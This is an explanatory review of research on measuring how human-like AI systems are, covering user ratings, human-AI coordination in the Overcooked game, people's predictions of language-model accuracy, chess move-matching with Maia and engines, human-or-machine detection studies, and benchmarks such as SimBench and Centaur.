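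The agreement between ratings and descriptions is reassuring, because the descriptions don't depend on Godspeed's word pairs. But the experiment compared two extreme versions of a single model, so it doesn't show that AnthroBench could predict which of two ordinary chatbots people would find more human. The prompts also changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which ones caused the difference.

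*Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study of three chatbots built from language models, found that an automated score for anthropomorphism did not align well with users' own impressions. A pilot this small can't settle much, and it doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' result, since an automated score may reliably distinguish very different systems and still fail to rank similar ones. Automated scores that look only at text also miss response speed, which more than a fifth of the users in the ten-country study mentioned.

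### Whose impression is it?

The ratings are poor measures of the system itself, because they can change a good deal while the model stays the same. In the ten-country study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave GPT-4o an average of 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. That gap of 0.69 is nearly twice the effect of switching from the least to the most human-like version in the larger experiment. Some of the gap may reflect how readily people in different countries give high scores, rather than how they saw the chatbot. Ratings also rose with age until about 50 and then fell.

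Raters may also disagree about what they are rating. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, argues that how human a robot seems can depend on whether the rater thinks its mental states are real. Suppose two people both say that a robot believes a toy is a horse. One means it literally, while the other is using shorthand for what the software is doing. If both think that human beliefs are real, the first will see the robot's mind as more like a person's, even though both watched the robot do the same thing. Datteri offers no experiment to support this philosophical argument, but a researcher could test it by asking raters what they meant.

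People's expectations also change. Bartneck and colleagues warned in 2009 that their questionnaires would probably give different results in twenty years, as people got used to robots. A chatbot's rating could therefore fall from one year to another because the public has become harder to impress.

None of this is a fault if the researcher wants to know what impression a system makes. Someone who worries that lonely people will become attached to a chatbot needs to know how human it seems to them in the app they use. It matters much less whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes as people or represents objects the way they do.

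Even then, the impression isn't enough to predict what people will do. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people play a game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, with a real incentive to choose well. People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, although they exchanged more messages with the more human-like one. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Human-like design increased reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan a version with human-like design and no added warmth reduced it. These national results are tentative because only about 100 people per country used each version. The conversations were also about everyday subjects, and people who want medical advice or comfort in a crisis might respond differently.

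## Does working with people show how human-like a system is?

Besides collecting ratings of the impression a system makes, researchers can record what happens when people work with it. They can measure how much a person and the system get done together, how well people predict what the system will do, and whether people treat it as they would treat another person. All three depend partly on how capable the system is, so a system may match a human partner on them because it is skilled and not because it resembles people.

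### A kitchen for two

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, whoever delivers it. The players can't talk, and in a narrow kitchen they easily block each other.

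Programs had already beaten experts at competitive games such as Go after training by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work badly in cooperative games. In one of their examples, a program plays as if the other player will choose well. Against an opponent, it scores 3 points if the opponent does choose well and 7 if the opponent blunders. With a partner, it scores 8 points if the partner chooses well but only 1 if the partner blunders. Programs that train together can also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, some learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood at once.

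To test their idea, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a clone, a program that copies what people do in each situation. They then trained an agent to score as many points as possible with the clone as its partner. They built a second clone from the other half to stand in for a person in simulated tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with this simulated person.

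Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the clone outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) later repeated part of the comparison in a copy of the smallest kitchen. Two copies of their self-play agent delivered about 7.5 soups a round, substantially more than the agent did with a person.

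The self-play agents' habits help explain the gap. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The clones were the most human-like programs in the study, since they predicted people's moves much better than the self-play agents did. Yet in simulation, a clone was generally a worse partner than the agent that had trained with it, so the most human-like program was not the best partner. This was partly because the clones were poor cooks. They sometimes repeated one action endlessly, and the researchers had to add random moves to get them unstuck.

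### Comparing the score with that of two people

A simple index of how well a system replaces a human partner divides the score of a system and a person by the score of two people:

$$J = \frac{\text{score of system and person}}{\text{score of two people}}$$

If two people deliver six soups and a person and the system deliver five, $J$ is 0.83. A perfect copy of a typical player would get about 1 on average. A machine that delivers six soups by itself while the person stands in a corner also gets 1, although it doesn't behave at all like a human partner. If it delivers nine, $J$ is 1.5, but that doesn't make it more human-like than a person.

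In some kitchens, Carroll and colleagues' agent scored significantly higher with people than people scored with one another. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. The average score with an expert human partner was 3.25, and one of the agents scored higher. They describe this agent as surpassing human-level performance, which is fair, but the score doesn't show whether it played like a person.

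The index also credits the system for adjustments that people make. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, point out that people can hide an agent's faults by doing the work themselves. In Carroll and colleagues' smallest kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was in the way. People worked this out and kept clear, which improved the pair's score even though the agent had not changed.

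Changing the denominator doesn't solve the problem. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study of 40 people that divided each score by what a standard self-play agent gets with its own copy in the same kitchen. This makes different kitchens easier to compare, but it leaves out pairs of people. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery. Few collisions suggest good coordination, but people also collide with each other, so an agent that never collided with anyone would be unlike a person in that respect. To use collisions as evidence of likeness, researchers would have to compare the agent's rate with the rate between people.

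### Good partners that never learned from people

Agents have since become much better at working with strangers. Liang and colleagues trained a program to generate simulated partners with many styles, then trained an agent with them. They tested it with 80 people in a harder kitchen, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The agent, trained without human data, scored 88, while the best earlier agent trained that way scored 64. Versions that also used recordings of people scored higher.

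Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a program that finds the agent's weaknesses by searching for simulated partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent. The agent then practises with these partners. In tests with 40 people, it scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method in the harder kitchen. In an easier kitchen the difference was not significant, perhaps because both methods were close to the highest possible score.

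Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work after all if a single agent had to cope with any kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this by training an agent with copies of itself in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Eighty people then played with this agent and with others in kitchens it had never seen. It outscored several of the other agents but scored below E3T, the best existing agent, which had trained in those kitchens. When the researchers tested E3T in 100 new kitchens, with other programs as partners, it scored nothing. An agent can therefore score highest with people even if its ability is extremely narrow.

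People nevertheless preferred working with Jha and colleagues' agent, and it collided with them least. The researchers suggest that it adapted more to its partner, which loses points when the partner has a poor plan. So an agent can be easy to work with without earning the best score. A person may also want something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose human partner is collecting tomatoes for a soup. The agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

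Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners:

1. They trained several agents by self-play in many kitchens and kept versions from early, middle and late in training, to get partners with different levels of skill.
2. They trained a new agent with those partners, again in many kitchens.
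3. During this training, the new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what its partner does.

This agent got the highest average score of the six that 73 people played with, in kitchens it had never trained in. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, with a well-trained partner, it tended to drop its onion in the nearest pot, which its partner would reliably fill. With a less trained partner, it tended to take the onion to a fuller pot, so that at least one soup would get made.

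This agent learned to work with people entirely from other machines, which is good evidence that a system doesn't need to copy people to be a good partner for them. It doesn't prove that the agent is unlike people, because two very different learners might both discover that keeping out of a partner's way helps. To find out, researchers would have to compare its moves with those of human players in the same situations, since a high joint score doesn't show whether the agent plays like a person.

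### Can people predict what a system can do?

People understand others largely by consulting their own minds, so they should find human-like systems easier to predict. Ying and colleagues expect this to make such systems better partners, because users would spend less effort working out odd behaviour. How well people predict a system might therefore indicate how human-like it is.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines people's predictions about what language models can do. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers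 concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce one. They also trained a small language model to predict people's revisions. It predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

A more capable model can give worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. If users recognise the first model's limits and ask it only about arithmetic, it gets everything right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and ask equally often about the three subjects, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

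To see how well people's expectations fit real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted estimates with the answers of eight models, using this score:

$$\frac{E[\,yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,]}{E[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,]}$$

Here $E$ is the average over many pairs of questions, $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will be right. The number $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count compared with right ones. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50 per cent if $\alpha$ is 1, and 99 per cent if $\alpha$ is 99.

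| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine.

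The reversal is small. The eight scores differ by only 0.013 at the 99 per cent threshold, and GPT-4 was still the best at 90 per cent. With a threshold as high as 99 per cent, the score is close to people's average doubt about answers that turn out to be wrong. Scores of about 0.38 or 0.39 therefore mean that people would have been roughly 60 per cent confident in wrong answers from any of these models.

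The study also can't show that people misjudged GPT-4 because it is unlike a person. GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, so people see it succeed more often and are more likely to expect it to get the next question right, even when it doesn't. A human expert who knew as much would raise expectations in the same way. To test whether being unlike a person matters apart from ability, researchers would need to show people answers from human experts who are as accurate as GPT-4, and see whether people predict the experts' performance better than GPT-4's.

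Some individual failures look strange. In one puzzle, Llama-2 kept track of which footballers had swapped positions, but it failed on another, almost identical puzzle. Anyone who saw a person solve the first would expect that person to solve the second. These are old models, though, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they get to know the technology.

### Human-like or merely familiar?

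People may predict a system well after using it for a while because it is regular and they are used to it. They can predict a lift better than they can predict a colleague, because they know what each button does and the lift does the same thing every time. Likewise, the people who learned to avoid the self-play agent's fixed route could predict it because it was rigid and they had watched it, not because it behaved like a person.

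Skill also seems to affect how predictable people are. Zhang and colleagues' agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and it did so more accurately for people who did better at the game. The researchers suggest that skilled players' movements are easier to predict. If people also find skilled partners easier to predict, a more capable system could become more predictable without becoming more human-like.

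To separate likeness from familiarity, researchers could test people who have never used a system as well as people who use it often. If likeness helps, newcomers should predict a human-like system better than a strange one the first time they use it. If familiarity helps, experienced users should predict the system better than newcomers, who should catch up with practice. Researchers should also ask the same people to predict a person as skilled as the system, because a perfectly human-like system would be about as hard to predict as that person. A system that is much easier to predict may be convenient to work with, but it is less human-like in this respect.

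### Do people behave differently with a machine?

Harel and Marron (2024), in *The Human-or-Machine Issue*, propose studying the person instead of the machine. They ask how someone's behaviour and feelings change when a partner in an everyday exchange is a machine, even one that acts just like a human, and set aside how to define intelligence. They cite research suggesting that people are briefer and less polite with chatbots, and more likely to swear or break off suddenly. They also expect people to be less patient with a machine's delays and to explain themselves more carefully to it. They present these as possibilities to test, and also want to find situations in which knowing what the partner is makes no difference.

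Carroll and colleagues may have found an effect of this kind by accident. They had told people that their partners were AI agents, and many people seemed more interested in testing the agents than in cooking. Some mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers discarded 41 games in which people had behaved like this, done nothing or stopped early. With those games included, their agent's lead over the ordinary self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance. Nobody played with a human partner under the same conditions, so it isn't certain that people would have treated a person better.

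McDonald and Gonzalez compared human partners with a self-play agent. Their results cover 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with the agent, all for 20 rounds in the same kitchen. Before playing with the agent, people saw a simulated waiting room, as if the website were looking for another participant.

The pairs of people improved steadily, while the human-agent teams delivered about the same number of soups throughout. The index $J$ therefore fell during the session, although the agent didn't change. The people working with the agent delivered a growing share of the soups themselves and left more of the other work to it, but the total score didn't show this shift.

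The difference in improvement probably has more to do with skill than with human-likeness. The agent could do most of the cooking by itself from the start, so the pair had little room to improve, whereas two people had to work out a shared plan. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, and their results don't distinguish people who thought their partner was human from people who didn't.

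In a second game, a simple form of volleyball, neither group improved much over 30 points. Rallies lasted longer against the agent, which was better than people at returning the ball. The longest rally lasted 1,169 time steps against the agent and 538 between two people. If the researchers had compared a strong human player with a weak one, they might have found a similar gap.

### What to hold fixed

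A fair comparison would separate what the partner does from what people believe about it. Suppose that a researcher gives people either a human partner or a system, tells half of each group that the partner is a person and the other half that it is a machine, and records the share of soups that the participant delivers. The results might look like this:

| | Told it is a person | Told it is a machine |
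|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | 50% | 60% |
| Partner is the system | 52% | 62% |

Here people's belief about whether their partner is human changes their behaviour by ten percentage points, and the actual partner changes it by two. A researcher who compared people who knew they had a human partner with people who knew they had a machine would find a gap of 12 points, and might wrongly attribute all of it to how the system plays. The full design requires lying to half of the participants. Harel and Marron list research among the cases where hiding a partner's identity might be ethical, but a researcher can avoid the lie by telling everyone that the partner may be a human or a machine.

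The human partner and the system should also be equally skilled, or the experiment will mainly measure the difference in their skill. A researcher could keep versions of the system from different stages of training, as Zhang and colleagues did, and pick the one that does as well with a standard partner as a typical person does. Speed, the number of practice rounds and the kitchen should also be the same for everyone.

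If people behave the same way with the system as with a human partner, that is evidence that the system is human-like, but only if the task could have revealed a difference. A self-play agent that always goes one way round the kitchen would be a useful check, as ELIZA was in the Turing tests. If people treat even that agent like a person, the measure isn't sensitive enough. The researcher should also compare the system's own moves with those of people in the same situations, as Carroll and colleagues did when they tested how well their agents predicted human play. This comparison is the most direct of these measures, because it doesn't depend on how people react.

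The joint score, the number of collisions and the accuracy of people's predictions are better treated as measures of compatibility. Someone who is only choosing a system to work with doesn't need to match its skill to a person's, because greater skill is part of what makes it useful. Researchers measuring likeness do need to match skill, but they can match a very capable system with ordinary people only by slowing it down or weakening it, and their result then applies to the weakened version.

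## Do intelligence and human-likeness come apart in tested systems?

Board games are a good place to look, because both ability and resemblance have accepted measures there. In chess, the measure of ability is playing strength, expressed as an Elo rating. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If the gap is $d$, the stronger player can expect this share of the points:

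$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Chess can show whether skill at a task and resemblance to people vary separately, although strength at one game isn't intelligence in the sense of success across many tasks. Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64 per cent of the score, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to take 91 per cent. Researchers measure resemblance by move-matching, which means showing a program positions from games between people and counting how often it picks the move that the person played.

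### Engines and imitators

For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took games from Lichess, a free chess website. They sorted the games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and collected about 500,000 test positions from each. They left out opening moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

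The researchers first tested how often two chess engines chose the same moves as humans. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, searches through possible continuations, and people usually make it beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. With depth limits from 1 to 15, it matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela learned by playing against itself, so the researchers tested versions from different stages of its training. The version that matched human moves most often did so 46 per cent of the time.

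Limiting how deeply the chess engine Stockfish searched made it play worse, but its mistakes weren't the ones beginners make. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia to predict the next move a person would make in a chess game. They kept the type of neural network that Leela uses but replaced its self-play games with human ones. They trained nine separate networks, each on 12 million games from a single rating band. Maia doesn't search. It picks the move it rates most likely, based on the position and the last few moves.

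| Program | Highest move-matching | Rating band where it reached this |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1900 players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each Maia best predicted the moves of players close to the level it had trained on. The lowest score of any Maia was 46 per cent, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That equals the engines' best score.

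So the stronger program isn't always the more human-like one. But as Leela learned and grew stronger, the share of its moves that matched people's rose from 26 to 46 per cent. This makes sense, since a program that has learned to move a threatened queen will agree with people more often than one that moves at random. Later gains in strength can add almost nothing to this agreement. Stockfish matched people about equally often at depths 11, 13 and 15, although these versions differ a good deal in strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that Stockfish gains strength "largely orthogonally" to how people do, or at right angles in the picture of arrows.

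Any two of the nine Maias also chose the same move 65 to 79 per cent of the time, more often than any Maia matched an engine. They play similarly even though they copy players of different strengths.

### What a matching score measures

A score of 100 per cent is impossible because people of the same rating play different moves. Suppose that in some position half of them choose move A, 30 per cent choose B and 20 per cent choose C. A program that always picks A matches 50 per cent of them. Two players picked at random from the group choose the same move only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, or 38 per cent, of the time, so by this measure the program is more human-like than a real player. A high score therefore shows that a program can predict what people usually do, which isn't quite the same as playing like a person.

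With that caution, the scores have kept rising. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games:

| Model | Move-matching |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted human chess moves better than Maia and Maia-2, two programs built for that task. It had an advantage because it received the moves leading up to each position, while Maia and Maia-2 received only the position in this comparison.

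The reference population is still a whole rating band. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow it by training Maia-2 further on the games of particular players. This raised average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that move-matching is a poor measure of individual style.

Monroe and colleagues also put their new network design into Leela, which gained over 100 Elo points and went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same design produced both the best imitator of human play and a better engine. Maia-3 was trained on human games and Leela on engine games.

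*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate networks with a single one that covers many skill levels by taking the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes experiments that keep the position and the network the same and vary this input from below 1100 to at least 2000. If the network plays a beginner's move at the lowest setting and a better one at the highest, its low-rated play doesn't show the limit of what it can do.

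### Mistakes under time pressure

Maia-3's developers, like Maia's, left out moves made in time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) included them in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two nearly identical networks, one with clock data as input and one without, and tested both on about 1.5 million positions.

Adding the clock as an input raised the share of human moves the network matched only from 55.5 to 56.2 per cent overall, but by 2.4 percentage points when players had less than 5 per cent of their time left. The clock had a clearer effect on mistakes, which Dziwniel and Lu measured by how far each move fell short of Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 on average with plenty of time and 136 with almost none. When time was that short, the network without the clock lost 14.9 less than people did on average, while the network with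 the clock was within 1.4 of the human average.

The researchers then kept the positions fixed and changed the clock time given to the network. In positions where players had been in real time trouble, people blundered at a rate of 11.6 per cent, and the network blundered at 11.4 per cent when given the true clock time. When it was given a clock time with plenty left, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. It played better but was less human-like, because the people it was copying were short of time.

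### Search that stays close to human play

Searching ahead makes an engine stronger, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that even a small search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people. In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues tried a search that keeps the program near human play. It chooses each move $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$h(a)\, e^{v(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $h(a)$ is how often people play the move, $v(a)$ is how good the search judges it to be, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how strongly the program is held to human habits. Of all the ways to spread probability $p$ over the moves, this one maximises

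$$\sum_a p(a)\,v(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{h(a)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average quality of the program's moves. The right-hand sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the program plays exactly as people do and grows as it departs from them. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, in move quality, for playing unlike people.

Suppose people play a weak move 80 per cent of the time and a better one 20 per cent of the time, and the moves have values of 0 and 1 respectively. If $\lambda$ is 1, the weights are $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$ and $0.2 \times e^1 = 0.54$, so the program picks the better move $0.54/1.34$, or 40 per cent, of the time.

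| $\lambda$ | Weight of the weak move | Weight of the better move | Better move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 10.92 | 93% |

If only one person in a thousand played the better move, the program would choose it 5 per cent of the time, even with $\lambda$ at 0.25. The program therefore improves mainly by choosing good moves that people play fairly often.

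In this example, every gain in strength takes the program further from the human frequencies. The experiments didn't always show this trade-off. Monroe and colleagues report that the search by Jacob and colleagues matched human moves slightly better than earlier methods and played more strongly than imitation alone. Allie, which uses the same kind of search, matched 55.9 per cent of moves with it and 55.7 per cent without it. That gain is tiny, but ordinary search made Maia much worse at matching human moves.

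Strength and human-likeness can improve together because $h$ is only a network's estimate of what people do. The network doesn't look ahead, whereas people do a little. Suppose that people find the better move 60 per cent of the time and the network's estimate is 20 per cent. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the program plays that move 65 per cent of the time, which makes it both stronger and closer to the human rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, it plays the move 93 per cent of the time, well above the human rate, and any further gain in strength makes it less human-like.

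Researchers later used the method in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. A player who can't anticipate people does badly in it, so staying close to human play can be part of playing well. *Matilda* (2026) describes a more recent chess program that combines search with Maia-3's predictions of human moves.

### Is imitation unrelated to performance?

Outside board games, researchers disagree about how closely ability and human-likeness are related. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (latest version September 2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Each judge saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The answers came from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, which included captioning photographs, associating words, holding conversations and naming the objects in a picture.

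The researchers measured how easy a system was to detect by averaging how often judges recognised people as people and how often they recognised machines as machines. The result is 0.5 if judges can't tell the difference and 1 if they are always right. Judges recognised 67 per cent of the human captions and 46 per cent of the machine captions, so the average for captions was 0.57. It was 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations.

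Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to imitate people had "minimal correlation" with conventional measures of performance. They made this comparison only for the captioning task, where they compared detectability with two standard scores, BLEU and CIDEr. For example, the model GIT had better captioning scores than the model BLIP but was worse at passing for human.

However, BLEU and CIDEr are odd measures of ability because they already measure a kind of resemblance to people. They give a caption a higher score when it shares more words and phrases with captions that people wrote for the same picture. The comparison shows that using the words people typically use and passing for a person are different achievements, but it shows much less about intelligence.

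Other results in the same study suggest that a system can be both capable and good at imitating people. Large general models such as ChatGPT were at least as hard to detect as older systems built only for captioning. In the object-naming task, Detectron had outstanding scores on the standard measures and also fooled judges most often, 49 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for the runner-up.

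The ranking also depended on the judge. Among the conversation systems, Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for a simple statistical classifier. A study that measured human-likeness with the classifier could therefore find a different relationship between human-likeness and ability.

Judges who asked their own questions in live conversations identified GPT-3.5 Turbo as an AI every time. The researchers suggest several reasons, including refusals that revealed what it was. They also suggest that it was less convincing as a person because it could easily discuss technical chemistry and physics, which most people can't.

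### Predicting what people will answer

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. It combines 20 collections of human answers to political surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires, given by participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer.

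The score compares the model's prediction with a guess that all answers are equally popular:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from people to model}}{\text{distance from people to equal shares}}\right)$$

The distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the differences between them. Suppose 70 per cent of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 30 per cent would do nothing. A prediction of equal shares is 0.2 away. A model that predicts 65 and 35 per cent is 0.05 away and scores 75. A model that predicts 95 and 5 per cent predicts the right majority but is 0.25 away, so it scores −25, worse than equal shares. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole collection, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people are evenly split.

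The best of the 45 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Within each family, larger models generally did better. For eight models, the researchers also had scores on five tests of ability:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 0.86 |
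| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between chatbots | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If the models were a random sample, the correlation of 0.94 with general knowledge would be compatible with a true value from about 0.69 to 0.99, and the correlation of 0.48 with mathematics with one from about −0.34 to 0.89. The link with general knowledge is therefore probably real, while the link with mathematics could be strong or absent.

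### How both results could be right

SimBench and the captioning study use "human-like" in different senses. SimBench tests whether a model can predict people, not whether it answers like them by default. Similarly, a sociologist may be able to predict how farmers will vote without being able to pass for a farmer. Knowing what people think is a form of knowledge, so it isn't surprising that models that know more about academic subjects also know more about people.

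The measures of ability also differ. Captioning scores depend almost entirely on how people phrase things, while MMLU-Pro has correct answers that don't depend on phrasing. If all the captioning systems are fairly hard to detect, chance can easily hide a real relationship between ability and detectability. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models is more likely to reveal one.

A strong correlation could also come from a shared cause. Suppose two small models score 30 and 40 on a knowledge test, and 20 and 10 at predicting people. Two large models score 70 and 80 for knowledge, and 50 and 40 at predicting people. The correlation across all four is 0.84, yet in each pair the more knowledgeable model is worse at predicting people. Size improves both scores, but the figures don't show that either ability helps the other.

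Hu and colleagues also held size constant by testing the same models with more time to reason before answering. Extra reasoning time usually helps with mathematics, but here Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose slightly, from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is poorly suited to predicting people's answers, which often come from quick rules of thumb. Models may therefore get better at predicting people by learning more, but not by thinking for longer.

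### Training on human choices

Training can also make a model more or less human-like, depending on the question. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests and give answers that people approve of. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this step. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and the tuned models did worse than the raw ones on the most divisive questions.

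This is probably because tuning rewards a single best answer, so a tuned model tends to overstate the majority view. Tuning can therefore make a model more useful but less accurate about how much people disagree.

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to train directly for human-likeness with Centaur, a model they presented in *Nature* in 2025. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained it further on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was better than psychologists' models of those experiments at predicting the choices of people whose data was not used in its training.

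Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. Namazova and colleagues (2025) accept that it predicts well, but found that it behaves differently from people when it acts as a participant itself. To predict someone's next choice, a model can use that person's earlier choices. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times running, "left" is a good guess whatever the reason. A model that plays the whole experiment has only its own earlier choices to go on, so small departures from human behaviour can build up. Schröder and colleagues (2025) reworded questions in ways that changed their meaning, and found that language models, including Centaur, didn't change their answers as people did.

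SimBench offers a separate check, because its questions differ from Centaur's training material. Centaur scored 8.5, better than the raw Llama model it came from but below the 16.6 scored by that model's ordinary instruction-tuned version. According to Hu and colleagues, the ordinary version did well on questions where people agree, while Centaur was better at preserving the spread of answers on questions where they disagree. All three models have the same underlying network, so training alone changed how human-like the model was and in what respect.

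### Do more capable models become less human-like?

Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* claims that models become less human-like as they improve, which is a stronger claim than that intelligence and human-likeness are independent. It argues that people think with little time, attention and memory, and that larger models escape these limits. Roundtable sells a service that checks whether web users are human, so it benefits if the difference lasts.

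The studies it cites support a weaker claim. In one, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Yuan Gao and colleagues had language models play a two-player game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request gives a clue to how many steps ahead the player is thinking.

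Nearly all the models and methods that Gao and colleagues tried failed to reproduce the spread of human requests. Newer and larger models weren't reliably closer to people, which is a good reason not to assume that models become more human-like as they improve. But showing that they become less human-like would require evidence from more than one game that the gap widens as models improve.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether more capable systems are also more human-like. Athreya and Malladi found that most of their vision models named silhouettes more accurately than people did, but that few of those models shared people's mistakes as much as people share one another's. Part of that shortfall arises because high accuracy limits error consistency, the measure of how much mistakes overlap. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's short written answers were harder to tell from people's than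 GPT-4's were, both for human judges and for a statistical model.

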